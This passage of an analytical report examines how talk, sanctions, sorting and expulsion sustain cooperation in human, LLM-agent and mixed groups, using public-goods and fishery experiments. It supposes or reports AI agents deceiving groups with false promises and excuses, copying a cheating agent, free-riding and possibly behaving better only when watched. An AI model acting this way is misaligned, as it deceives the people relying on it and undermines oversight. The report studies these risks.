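Talk also reveals who is likely to cooperate. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributes about 74% of this increase to people judging how cooperative their opponent was and responding to that. Such judgments protect someone who can refuse to cooperate with a likely defector. In a public goods game, though, a member who spots a defector can't withhold contributions from that person alone, because the whole group shares the benefit of every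 contribution. It is also unclear how well people could judge an AI agent from text, without a face or voice.

### Talk, sanctions or both

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared talk alone, sanctions alone, and one conversation followed by repeated chances to sanction. In this line of experiments, as reported in Ostrom's chapter, eight people each had 25 tokens a round to divide between a shared resource and a safe investment. The group earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, and the group would then get only 39% of the possible net yield (what the resource earns beyond what the same tokens would have earned in the safe investment).

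| What members could do | Net yield, as a share of the maximum | After subtracting fees and fines | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor sanction | 21% | – | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Sanction only | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, with sanctions imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk, then vote to adopt sanctions | 93% | 90% | 4% |

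Sanctions alone left groups worse off than no sanctions, because members spent so much on fining each other. Sanctions worked well when members had talked first. Alsobay and colleagues similarly found that punishment helps more when members can chat. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later computerised resource experiment by Ostrom and others, whose results also favoured communication.

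The 90% in the last row probably slightly overstates the effect of the combination. It comes from groups that chose to adopt sanctions, and these may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups with sanctions could also see how much each member, identified by a computer number, had put in, while groups that only talked could not. Seeing these contributions may explain some of the improvement.

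### A member who promises and then defects

These experiments had no planted liar, but plenty of participants broke agreements on their own. The payoff rules show how much one such person could cost the group. If members put *X* tokens into the resource in total, the net yield as a share of the maximum is

$$\frac{X(72-X)}{36^2}$$

Suppose the eight members agree on 36 tokens, or 4.5 each on average, and seven keep their word.

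| Tokens the eighth member puts in | Group's net yield | Eighth member's net earnings, compared with keeping the agreement | Each other member's net earnings, compared with everyone keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 100% | same | same |
| 10 | 98% | 1.9 times | 15% lower |
| 20 | 81% | 2.5 times | 43% lower |
| 25 | 68% | 2.4 times | 57% lower |

This helps explain why groups that talked repeatedly reached 99% of the maximum in another version of the game, where each member had only 10 tokens. Groups that didn't talk reached 34%. With only 10 tokens, members had less to gain by cheating, and one cheat could hardly harm the group. Limiting what any one member can take may therefore protect a group better than promises do.

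In the 25-token version with talk before every round, people broke agreements about 13% of the time, or roughly one member in eight. The average yield was 73%, between the 68% and 81% expected with one heavy defector. This suggests that the others mostly kept their word and that one cheat did not usually make cooperation collapse. The comparison is only rough, though. In groups that talked once, a quarter of members broke the agreement. Two heavy defectors putting in 20 tokens each would have cut the yield to 26%, but these groups achieved 55%, so many of the violations must have been small or concentrated in a few groups.

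Members who could only talk knew from the results that somebody had defected, but not who, so they could scold only the group as a whole. Scolding may shame an ordinary person into cooperating, but it won't stop a member who will defect whatever anyone says.

### Discussion among AI agents

Piatti and colleagues tested the value of discussion in GovSim by removing it. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B, the four models that had kept the resource going for a full year in more than 10% of runs. All four are now old. Overuse, the share of catches above the sustainable level, averaged about 24% for these models when they could talk and was 22% higher when they couldn't. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 22% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, so overuse without discussion could be about 29% or about 46%.

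Discussion seems to have helped these agents mainly with the arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. In groups, most conversations produced a limit at or below the sustainable level. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory also lengthened survival by four months on average. The sentence stated how much each agent could take before the stock would shrink if everyone took the same amount. Moir's players got comparable information and soon ignored it. People apparently knew what to do but needed a reason to trust each other, while the agents often didn't know what to do. Discussion may therefore matter less for newer models that can do the calculation themselves.

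The agents rarely used discussion to discipline anyone. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify what the agents said. About 54% was negotiation, 45% was sharing information or proposing solutions, and 1% was excuses and punishment. A large catch caused concern among the other agents, but the one responsible usually avoided the subject. These groups had no planted defector, so their agents had less reason to complain than agents in a group with one.

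Discussion did not reliably protect groups from a defector. In one run, the greedy newcomer described earlier cut its catch after talking to the others, but groups with this newcomer still failed sooner on average. The groups in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' study could also talk, but the defectors still usually emptied the lake.

### An agreement, a warning or a lie

Discussion helps the others agree, but a defector can use it to deceive them. Suppose an agent in a group of four intends to take 25 tons of fish from the lake every month. If it says so, the other three can sustain the fish stock by cutting their own catches to 8.3 tons each. If it falsely promises to take 10, they will take 10 each, and the stock will start to shrink.

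In GovSim everyone sees the catches at the end of the month, so the lie is easy to detect. The defector then needs an excuse the others will accept, perhaps that it misread the limit and will make up for it next month. The table shows what happens if the others believe this excuse and keep taking 10 tons each.

| Months for which the others believe the promise | Fish left at the start of the next month | Most that each of the three can then take without the stock falling further |
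|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 90 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 70 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 30 | lake can't be saved |

If the others believe the defector's false promise for one month, it does little harm. If they believe it for three months, they can't save the lake even by taking nothing, because the defector's 25 tons alone would leave 5 tons in the lake, which would grow back to only 10.

A warning from an honest member would shorten this delay, and agents in Vaid's coding teams did sometimes act on warnings. But a defector can also warn the group about an innocent member. Members can check an accusation if they see who took what, but if they see only the total, they have to choose whom to believe, and the liar may well be more persuasive. The support-desk agent could likewise tell its colleagues every morning that it had updated the guide. With an edit history that includes names, they could check this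 without any discussion.

### Agreeing on a rule by vote

Agents can also settle on a common rule without a conversation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of LLM agents fish a shared lake without telling them how their choices affected their payoffs. Each agent chose how hard to fish, and its catch rose with its effort and with the stock of fish. It then consumed a fixed amount, and starved if its savings ran out. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. At the end of each round, each agent proposed a rule in ordinary language, the group voted, and everyone saw the winning rule. Agents also saw how well some of the others had done, so they could copy the successful ones.

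Gupta and colleagues started some groups with altruistic beliefs, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", some with selfish ones, and some with a mixture. When the lake was half full, the fish stock grew by 10% a round in the harsh version and by 30% in the rich one. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

In the rich version, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to 50 rounds, while groups running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o lasted about 30. In the harsh version, groups running these three models survived longer when they started out altruistic, and groups running smaller models failed early whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich version, however, altruistic groups running smaller models sometimes fished so little that an agent starved.

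Gupta and colleagues tested what voting contributed by removing voting, information about others' success, or both in groups running DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither vote on a rule nor learn from others' success | 16.2 |
| Learn from others' success | 17.6 |
| Vote on a rule | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure is an estimate. The paper compares each version with an overall average of 21.0 rounds, and the sample sizes in its tests imply that this average includes all four versions.

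Voting helped, but letting agents learn from successful members seems to have undone some of the benefit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied short-term winners, who in a fishery are often the ones overfishing. Vaid found similar imitation. A common rule may therefore protect a group better if members can't see how well a rule-breaker is doing, although they do need to see that someone is breaking it.

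The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups running the other two models averaged 32.3. Groups that started selfish and had only voting lasted 38.2 rounds, longer than the average for voting groups. This doesn't necessarily mean they cooperated better, because they were also less likely to starve.

Votes are not binding, so an agent could support a low limit and then ignore it. Gupta and colleagues did not deliberately include such an agent. Their results show that groups whose members start with selfish beliefs can agree on a workable rule, but not what happens when one member secretly breaks a rule that the rest are keeping.

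### People talking to a chatbot

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether communication helps people cooperate when one partner is an AI. Their 234 participants played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, each with either a chatbot running GPT-5.2 or another person. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. People playing with the chatbot knew it was a chatbot, and it started each game with no memory of earlier games.

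| Partner and opportunity to talk | Participants | Rounds in which they cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| Chatbot, chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| Chatbot, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation per game was enough to raise cooperation. The 8-point difference between human and bot partners is less certain, because it was borderline significant statistically and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The people who chatted with the bot were also in Lancaster, while those in the other two conditions were in Birmingham. The change of city is unlikely to explain the 35-point rise in cooperation, but it could explain part of the 8-point difference. The experiment also had no human pairs who couldn't talk, so we can't tell whether talking helps more with a machine or with a person.

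Communication could support cooperation fairly easily in this game. A player who defects gains 7 points immediately but loses 13 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating, and can expect four more rounds. Even a selfish player therefore benefits from cooperating with a partner who will retaliate against defection, so the players only had to convince each other that they would cooperate.

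Anwar and Georgalos think further talk added nothing in their experiment because the chatbot was so reliable that people had little to repair. It cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of games in every condition, and when people could chat with it, it was the first to defect in only about 20 of 882 games. Further talk did help in a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, which used the same payoffs but only human players. Chatting before every round raised cooperation to 90%, from 79% with one chat per game. Those players saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, so they had more misunderstandings to repair.

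The experiment therefore doesn't show what people do when a chatbot lies, but it gives some reason for concern. Anwar and Georgalos estimated people's strategies from their choices. When people could chat before every round, about 40% of those playing with the chatbot seemed to cooperate whatever it did, compared with 15% of those playing with a person. Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit. However, their choices look the same as those of conditional cooperators until a player defects, and only 16% of rounds with the chatbot came after a defection. Some of the 40% would probably have stopped cooperating with a partner that broke a promise.

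Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants nearly always kept promises of conditional cooperation but carried out only half of their threats to punish defection. Judging from their counts, this seems to describe the chatbot much better than the people. In 108 cases, a player threatened to punish a defection and the partner then defected. When people could chat before every round, they sent only about 14 messages containing a threat, so at least 94 of the 108 threats must have come from the chatbot. A person who noticed that the chatbot punished only about half of the defections it had threatened to punish could take advantage of it.

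### From pairs to groups

Experiments with pairs can show that people take an AI's words seriously and cooperate with it as a result, but not how people would respond to a liar in a group. Group members may not know who broke a promise, and they can't cut their contributions without also hurting the members who kept their promises.

Full cooperation in a group also requires more people to keep their promises than in a pair. If each partner independently cooperates in 85% of rounds, a person with one partner sees full cooperation in 85% of rounds, but a person with three partners sees it in only 61%. Conditional cooperators in the group would often react to someone's lapse, even with no committed defector among them.

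Research on human groups gives mixed evidence on how well communication protects cooperation from a defector. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 experiment in which chat before a four-player game raised initial cooperation from near zero to almost complete. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which strangers could make structured, binding promises but could monitor each other only at the group level, and cooperation did not increase.

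## Does changing who is in the group protect cooperation?

Groups of people cooperate much better when they can keep free-riders out, or when someone groups the cooperators together. Removing a member also works on a defector that ignores punishment and talk, because the defector doesn't have to change. The difficulty is knowing whom to remove. Past contributions predict fairly well what a person will give next, but they may not predict what an AI agent will give.

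### Spreading free-riders out or gathering them together

Suppose 16 people play the four-player game described earlier, in four groups. Twelve give all 20 tokens and four give nothing. An organiser can put one free-rider in each group or all four in the same group.

| | One free-rider in each group | All four in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributor ends with | 24 | 32 |
| Each free-rider ends with | 44 | 20 |
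| Total for all 16 | 464 | 464 |

Sorting increases the total earnings of the 16 only if people change how much they give. Otherwise, it just moves the benefits to the people whose contributions produced them.

In the matching model from earlier, that gain is large. If the twelve cooperators start at 20 tokens and exactly match what the rest of their group gave, they contribute 2,400 tokens over ten rounds when the free-riders are in other groups, but only about 710 when each group has one. If they match only 80%, they contribute about 1,070 without free-riders in their groups and 510 with them. Sorting roughly doubles their contributions in that case, but they give very little by round ten either way.

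When agents share a stock, grouping the greedy ones together helps even if no agent changes its behavior in response to the others. Suppose four lakes follow the GovSim rules, with four agents at each lake. Twelve of the agents catch 10 tons a month each, and the other four are greedy and catch 25 each. With one greedy agent at each lake, all four lakes are empty in month 4, after a total catch of 780 tons. If the greedy agents share one lake, they empty it in the first month, but the other three lakes last all year and the total catch is 1,540 tons.

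### Sorting people by what they gave before

In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) tested grouping people by how much they contribute, using 231 students in St. Gallen. The students first played a single round in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.6 per token. They didn't know that their contributions would affect who they played with later, so they had no reason to look generous. Gächter and Thöni then put the top three contributors in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They told the students what their new group members had contributed, and the groups played ten rounds. Other students played in random groups.

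These are the average contributions in the sessions without punishment. The figures for the lowest third follow from the other averages.

| | First game, before sorting | Sorted groups, ten rounds | Random groups, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest third | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Lowest third | 0.8 | 8.3 | about 5 |
| All groups | – | 13.9 | 9.5 |

Gächter and Thöni ranked the random groups afterwards by how much they had given. The sorted cooperators did better than the top third of these groups, even though that third includes the ones that happened to turn out best. The sorted free-riders also compare well with the bottom third, but perhaps only because it includes the random groups that turned out worst.

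The most informative groups are the middle ones, which started at about the same level as the middle random groups and then gave more. Gächter and Thöni suspect that these people were willing to cooperate but wary of free-riders, and relaxed once they found there were none. This result supports the idea that people give less when others let them down. It is harder to explain if contributions fall mainly because players learn that giving costs them money, since giving cost just as much in the sorted groups.

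The free-riders also changed their behaviour. Students who had given almost nothing to strangers gave each other 8.3 tokens a round, then gave almost nothing in the final round. Perhaps they realised there was nobody left to exploit, or hoped that some of the others would match them. An agent that always gives nothing wouldn't respond this way.

The most cooperative sorted groups gave as much without punishment as the best random groups gave with it, and they lost nothing to fines. But punishment seemed less effective among free-riders who were grouped together. When they could punish each other, they gave 8.8 tokens, compared with 14.1 in the lowest third of random groups with punishment, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

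Whether sorting works depends on what the organiser sorts by. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, found that a person's first contribution is a useful measure of how cooperative they are. In the working-paper version, cooperators gave significantly more when people were grouped by their contributions than when they were grouped at random. Gächter and Thöni think such sorting can help even when people don't know about it. But they cite a 1999 experiment by Ockenfels and Weimann that sorted people by what they had given over ten rounds and found no effect. Over ten rounds, a selfish person has reason to give so that others will keep giving, so the amount people give may reveal little about how cooperative they are.

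### When grouping depends on giving

An organiser can also announce that contributions will determine who plays with whom. *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping* studies a rule that ranks everyone by contribution and then divides them into groups of equal size, so a player who gives more can be placed with group members who also give more.

Suppose each of the 16 players above gives either 0 or 20 tokens, and ties are broken at random. If all four free-riders give nothing, they end up in the same group and each finishes with 20 tokens. A free-rider who switched to giving all 20 could expect to finish with about 30. The rule therefore gives some free-riders a selfish reason to contribute.

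Some players can still do better by free-riding. A single free-rider among 15 contributors ends with 44 tokens, because three contributors have to fill the rest of its group. Two free-riders end with 36 each. If a third player joined them, all three would end with 28, slightly less than the 29.7 a contributor can expect when there are two free-riders. So the players could settle at 14 contributors and two free-riders, because nobody would gain by switching.

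Sorting into equal-sized groups can't isolate one determined defector, which is a serious limit. It only determines which three people share a group with the defector.

### Letting members choose each other

People can sort themselves into groups. Page, Putterman and Unel (2005), in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, let participants say whom they wanted to be grouped with. Sixteen people played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens each. After every third round up to round 18, they saw each person's average contribution and could pay a small fee to rank the others. The computer then grouped people who had ranked each other highly.

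People gave 7.0 tokens on average with regrouping, compared with 3.8 in fixed groups without punishment. Fixed groups that could punish gave about the same amount, 7.1, but earned 81% of the possible maximum, while regrouped players earned 88%. With both regrouping and punishment, contributions rose to 8.1, but earnings were 86% of the maximum, slightly lower than with regrouping alone.

The first group to form gave the most, and each later group gave less than the one before. Some of this cooperation came from selfish people imitating cooperators, because they had to give to get generous partners. Page and colleagues compared behaviour in the middle of the game with behaviour in the last round, and infer that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority only wanted money.

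Letting people choose their group protects cooperation only if the group can also refuse them. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, describe an earlier experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which anyone could join any group. Cooperators couldn't keep free-riders from following them, and the groups sustained little cooperation. Being able to leave can also work as a threat, which Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, distinguish from the benefit of choosing good partners at the start. At work, people often can't choose an AI agent or leave it, because their employer decides which agent joins the team.

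### Voting members out

Cinyabuguma and colleagues let groups expel members. Their 128 participants played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each member received 10 tokens a round and earned 0.2 tokens for every token in the pot. After every round except the last, members saw what each person had given and could vote to expel anyone, which took half the votes. If an expulsion succeeded, each person who voted for it paid a quarter of a token. The expelled person joined a second group for the remaining rounds, where members received only 5 tokens a round and could not vote.

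| | Contributions in round 1 | Contributions later | People expelled, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | under 20% in the last seven rounds | – |
| Expulsion, after playing without it | 83% | 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first time | 87% | 90–94% until round 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second time | 95% | 100% in rounds 10–13 | 1.25 |

People gave more from the first round, before anyone had been expelled, so the threat of expulsion accounted for much of the effect. Votes that failed to expel a member also served as warnings. After each vote against a member, that member's next contribution rose by roughly 0.4 tokens.

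In round 15, when members could no longer vote to expel anyone, contributions fell sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that relying on the threat left members little chance to learn to trust each other. But in Gächter and Thöni's most cooperative groups, the typical member still gave all 20 tokens in the last round. Bringing willing people together seems to produce longer-lasting cooperation than threatening a mixed group with expulsion. Threats also seem to work best before the vote. Lowen and Schmitt (2013), in *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed one expulsion vote, after round 5. Adding a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions in the rounds before it.

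The number of free-riders matters too. Kerr and colleagues found that the threat of exclusion could offset a few free-riders but not a majority, and it may work better in smaller groups. Under Cinyabuguma and colleagues' rule, seven cooperators in a group of 16 couldn't expel anyone without help from a free-rider. They might get that help, because low contributors in that experiment cast more votes against other low contributors than high contributors did.

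Threatening to expel a defector that never changes has no effect, but expelling it still protects the group. If 15 members give everything and one gives nothing, the defector ends each round with 40 tokens and the others with 30. The others can expel it by paying a quarter of a token each, once, whereas punishing it would cost them tokens every round.

### What a group gets back by removing a defector

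After that expulsion, the 15 contributors still have 30 tokens each, because every token contributed in this game pays 0.2 to each member however many members there are. In the four-player game, the three contributors also have 24 tokens each before and after the defector leaves, if each token contributed still pays 0.4 to each member. But if the pot still grows by a factor of 1.6 and only three people divide it, they have 32 each.

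The support desk's shared guide is of the first kind. Removing the agent that writes no notes doesn't make the guide longer, though it may stop colleagues from giving up or following the agent's example. A fixed team bonus is of the second kind, since fewer people share it after a removal. At a lake, removing an agent that takes 25 tons of fish a month leaves those fish for others to catch or for the stock to regrow.

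The group usually has to replace the defector to recover the missing contributions, but newcomers can also reduce cooperation. In *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games*, Grund, Harbring and Thommes (2016) formed new groups from people who had previously played either with the same partners or with new people each round. These backgrounds affected cooperation only when exactly one person who had been playing with strangers joined people who had been partners, and those groups cooperated significantly less.

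Grund and colleagues think the old members mistook the newcomer for a bad apple. They became less cooperative towards the newcomer and towards each other. Certain information could prevent this mistake, so a manager who replaces a free-riding agent may need to show the team that the new one contributes, especially if the team is already contributing less because of the old one.

### Adding agents that always give

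Instead of removing defectors, an organiser can add members that always cooperate, which Hu and colleagues call anchoring agents. In their experiment, one such bot among ten players almost stopped the usual decline in what the LLM agents gave, and two reversed it. The experiment covered 108 games, with 972 LLM agents besides the bots.

Agents saw what each member had given in half the games and only the average in the other half. Showing individual contributions slowed the decline by 3.1 percentage points a round, about as much as adding one bot. A group that has no member who can give everything could try showing individual contributions first.

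Hu and colleagues doubt that the bots changed the other agents' motives. Because the effect didn't last among strangers, they conclude that the agents had complied strategically without adopting a norm of cooperation. But conditional cooperators might also give less among strangers, since they have no evidence that anyone else in the new group will give.

The other evidence about motives is also weak. Agents with two bots underestimated the others' contributions by 5 points more than agents without bots, which Hu and colleagues read as scepticism. But expecting each round to repeat the last would account for about 4 of those 5 points, because contributions were rising with two bots and falling without them. Agents with bots also used slightly fewer words about risk and self-interest in their reasoning. This pattern is hardly convincing, because words about self-interest fell from 1.31 per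 100 characters without bots to 1.22 with one bot, but were back at 1.29 with two.

Contributions varied more between models than between treatments. With strangers, Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Yet GPT-4.1 had started the original game by giving about 12 percentage points more than DeepSeek-V3. Sorting by first contributions works for people, but here it would have put GPT-4.1 with the cooperators.

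The one exception was that GPT-4.1 agents gave more to strangers, by about 2 tokens out of 10, if they had played with two bots and everyone's contributions had been visible. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model behaved well because it was being watched, but they didn't test this directly. As long as the bots stay, it may not matter for the original group why agents give.

### How many helpful bots, and what should they do?

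In theory, more bots aren't always better. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models a network in which each player either cooperates or defects with all its neighbours. Cooperating costs the player *c* and gives the neighbour *b*. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Bots occupy random places in the network and follow a fixed rule, and in the main version players don't copy them.

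Some bots are neutral, neither giving nor taking anything. Others play tit for tat, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. If each player has *k* neighbours and cooperation can't survive without help, the share of tit-for-tat bots has to exceed

$$p^* = \frac{(c/b)\,k - 1}{k-1}$$

before cooperators make up more than half of the ordinary players in the long run. In the example that Fu and colleagues plot, players have four neighbours and cooperating gives the neighbour 3.5 times what it costs. The table applies their formulas to that case.

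| Bots in the network | Share of bots needed for cooperators to exceed half | Best share of bots | Cooperators among ordinary players at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42% |
| Neutral | 17% | about 50% | 56% |
| Tit for tat | 5% | about 40% | 78% |

Even neutral bots help cooperation, because they separate cooperators from some of the defectors who would exploit them. But too many bots also separate cooperators from each other and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy.

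Under the same formula, neither bots that always cooperate nor bots that always defect ever raise the share of cooperators above half. If either kind makes up a fifth of the network, about 44% of the ordinary players cooperate, barely more than the 42% with no bots. An always-cooperating bot gives players no reason to stop defecting, because it helps cooperators and defectors equally, while cooperators still give up some of their own payoff to help it.

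Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?* describes similar results from a public goods model by Christoph Adami and a colleague. Agents that always cooperated weren't enough to change the other players' behaviour. When players could control the agents, they let the agents cooperate for them and kept the benefits. Agents that mirrored the players made cooperation easier to establish.

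These results seem to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose always-giving bots worked well. The results probably differ because the other members respond differently. Players in the models copy whichever strategy earns more, and a generous bot doesn't change which one does. LLM agents seem to follow what others give, so a generous bot raises their contributions by raising the average. People may do some of both, though in Mutzner and colleagues' mixed groups they followed the average only weakly.

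Fu and colleagues' model has no human participants, and a share of 40% is very different from one agent in a team. The model also assumes that payoffs influence players only slightly. Its mild prediction for defecting bots is especially risky to apply to real teams because, in the model's main version, players copy each other but never a bot, whereas many of Vaid's agents readily copied a cheating agent.

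### Choosing between human and AI partners

People in mixed groups can sort themselves well only if they can tell who is trustworthy. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 675 people. A selector received 10 points, could ask each of two candidates a question, and then either kept the points or gave them to one candidate. The chosen candidate received triple the amount, 30 points, and returned an amount decided beforehand. Everyone played with different people each time, so selectors couldn't build up a record of any one candidate.

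In some groups, half the candidates were bots running GPT-4o. They returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in those groups returned 11.4. Keeping the points was worth 10, so choosing a bot was by far the best option. The bots were also easy to spot, because their messages averaged 120 characters, while people's averaged 48.

Selectors who didn't know that bots were present chose people 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They thought bots would return 13.7 points, far less than they did. By the last round they also expected 13.7 from people, who returned 9.7. They seem to have noticed that some candidates were generous but attributed the bots' generosity to people.

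In a second experiment, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, and in half the groups each candidate was labelled as a person or a bot. With labels, selectors chose people 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five, so the machine penalty disappeared with experience. Labels also reduced the amount selectors lost by choosing badly, from 3.9 points a round to 2.7.

Jiang and colleagues tested generous bots, so their results don't show how well people avoid a selfish one. If the same confusion occurred with selfish bots, people in a group without labels might blame each other for a bot's free-riding. Labels would prevent that, but they would also encourage people to judge machines as a class, so people could exclude a reliable agent because another one defected.

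### Which agent does the record belong to?

Sorting, choosing and expelling all depend on a record of who did what. A person's record stays with that person, but an AI agent's record could belong to its name, its underlying model, its instructions, its memory or the company that runs it, and any of these can change while the others stay the same.

An expelled agent might return under a new name. In the four-player game, a defector gains 12 tokens a round, and the three contributors lose 24 in total. If the group needs two rounds to expel a defector, requiring a refundable deposit of more than 24 tokens from each newcomer would make defecting unprofitable. A deposit of 48 would also repay the contributors, even if the agent didn't care about losing it. Honest newcomers would get their deposits back, but some might not be able to afford them.

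A company could also control expulsion votes by running many copies of its agent. Under Cinyabuguma and colleagues' rule, a company with eight copies in a group of 16 could expel anyone. Giving each company one vote would prevent this, provided the group knew which company ran each agent.

Replacing an agent with a copy doesn't help if the fault lies in the model or its instructions. In Yadav and colleagues' o3 groups, for example, replacing one o3 agent with another would have changed nothing. A fresh copy may help if the fault comes from what the agent has seen. In Vaid's experiments, when an agent saw a cheat accepted, it had little effect on the next problem if a fresh agent took over.

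A company can also change the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name, and the agent's record then describes the old model. Even without such a change, the record may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave, as GPT-4.1's behaviour with strangers suggests. A more useful record would list the model version and instructions along with the contributions, and the group would test the agent again whenever the version or instructions changed.

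### Excluding the wrong member

People in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment mostly voted sensibly. Everyone they expelled was either the lowest contributor or the next lowest, expelled at the same time as the lowest. But a few members voted against high contributors. Most of the expelled members had also given something in the round when they were voted out, and these contributors gave just over 6 tokens out of 10 on average. If they had stayed and kept giving that much, each would have added 1.2 tokens a round to every other member's earnings.

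Conditional cooperators are at particular risk of exclusion. In a group of three exact matchers and one defector, the matchers' contributions fall from 20 tokens to about 4 by round 5. A rule that excludes anyone who gives less than 5 tokens would exclude only the defector if it applied from round 1. If it started in round 5, it would exclude all four members.

Small errors also add up. Suppose a monitoring system in a group of 16 always detects the one free-rider but has a 2% chance each round of wrongly flagging each cooperator. If one flag is enough for exclusion, the group will lose about four of its 15 cooperators over 15 rounds. Requiring two flags in a row would reduce the expected loss to less than one cooperator per ten such groups, as long as the errors are independent, and would let the free-rider stay for only one more round. A lake's fish stock can survive one extra month of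 overfishing early on, but may collapse if it is already low.

People expelled from a group can do badly. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, each expelled person received only 5 tokens a round and earned about that much, since most of them soon contributed nothing. They would have had at least 10 in an ordinary group where nobody cooperated. Each token contributed paid 0.2 tokens to every member, so the group of expelled people needed more than five members to gain from contributing, and it never had that many. Average earnings were still higher with expulsion than without it, even counting the people expelled. But expelled people also lost half their tokens, so we can't separate the fear of exclusion from the fear of that fine in this experiment.

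Gächter and Thöni's free-riders did much better. They kept their 20 tokens, played in a full group of three and cooperated with each other until near the end. Someone running a system that includes people could therefore give excluded members a workable group of their own and a way back. Excluding an AI agent mainly harms whoever relied on its work. If its company just moves it to another team, its free-riding harms that team instead.
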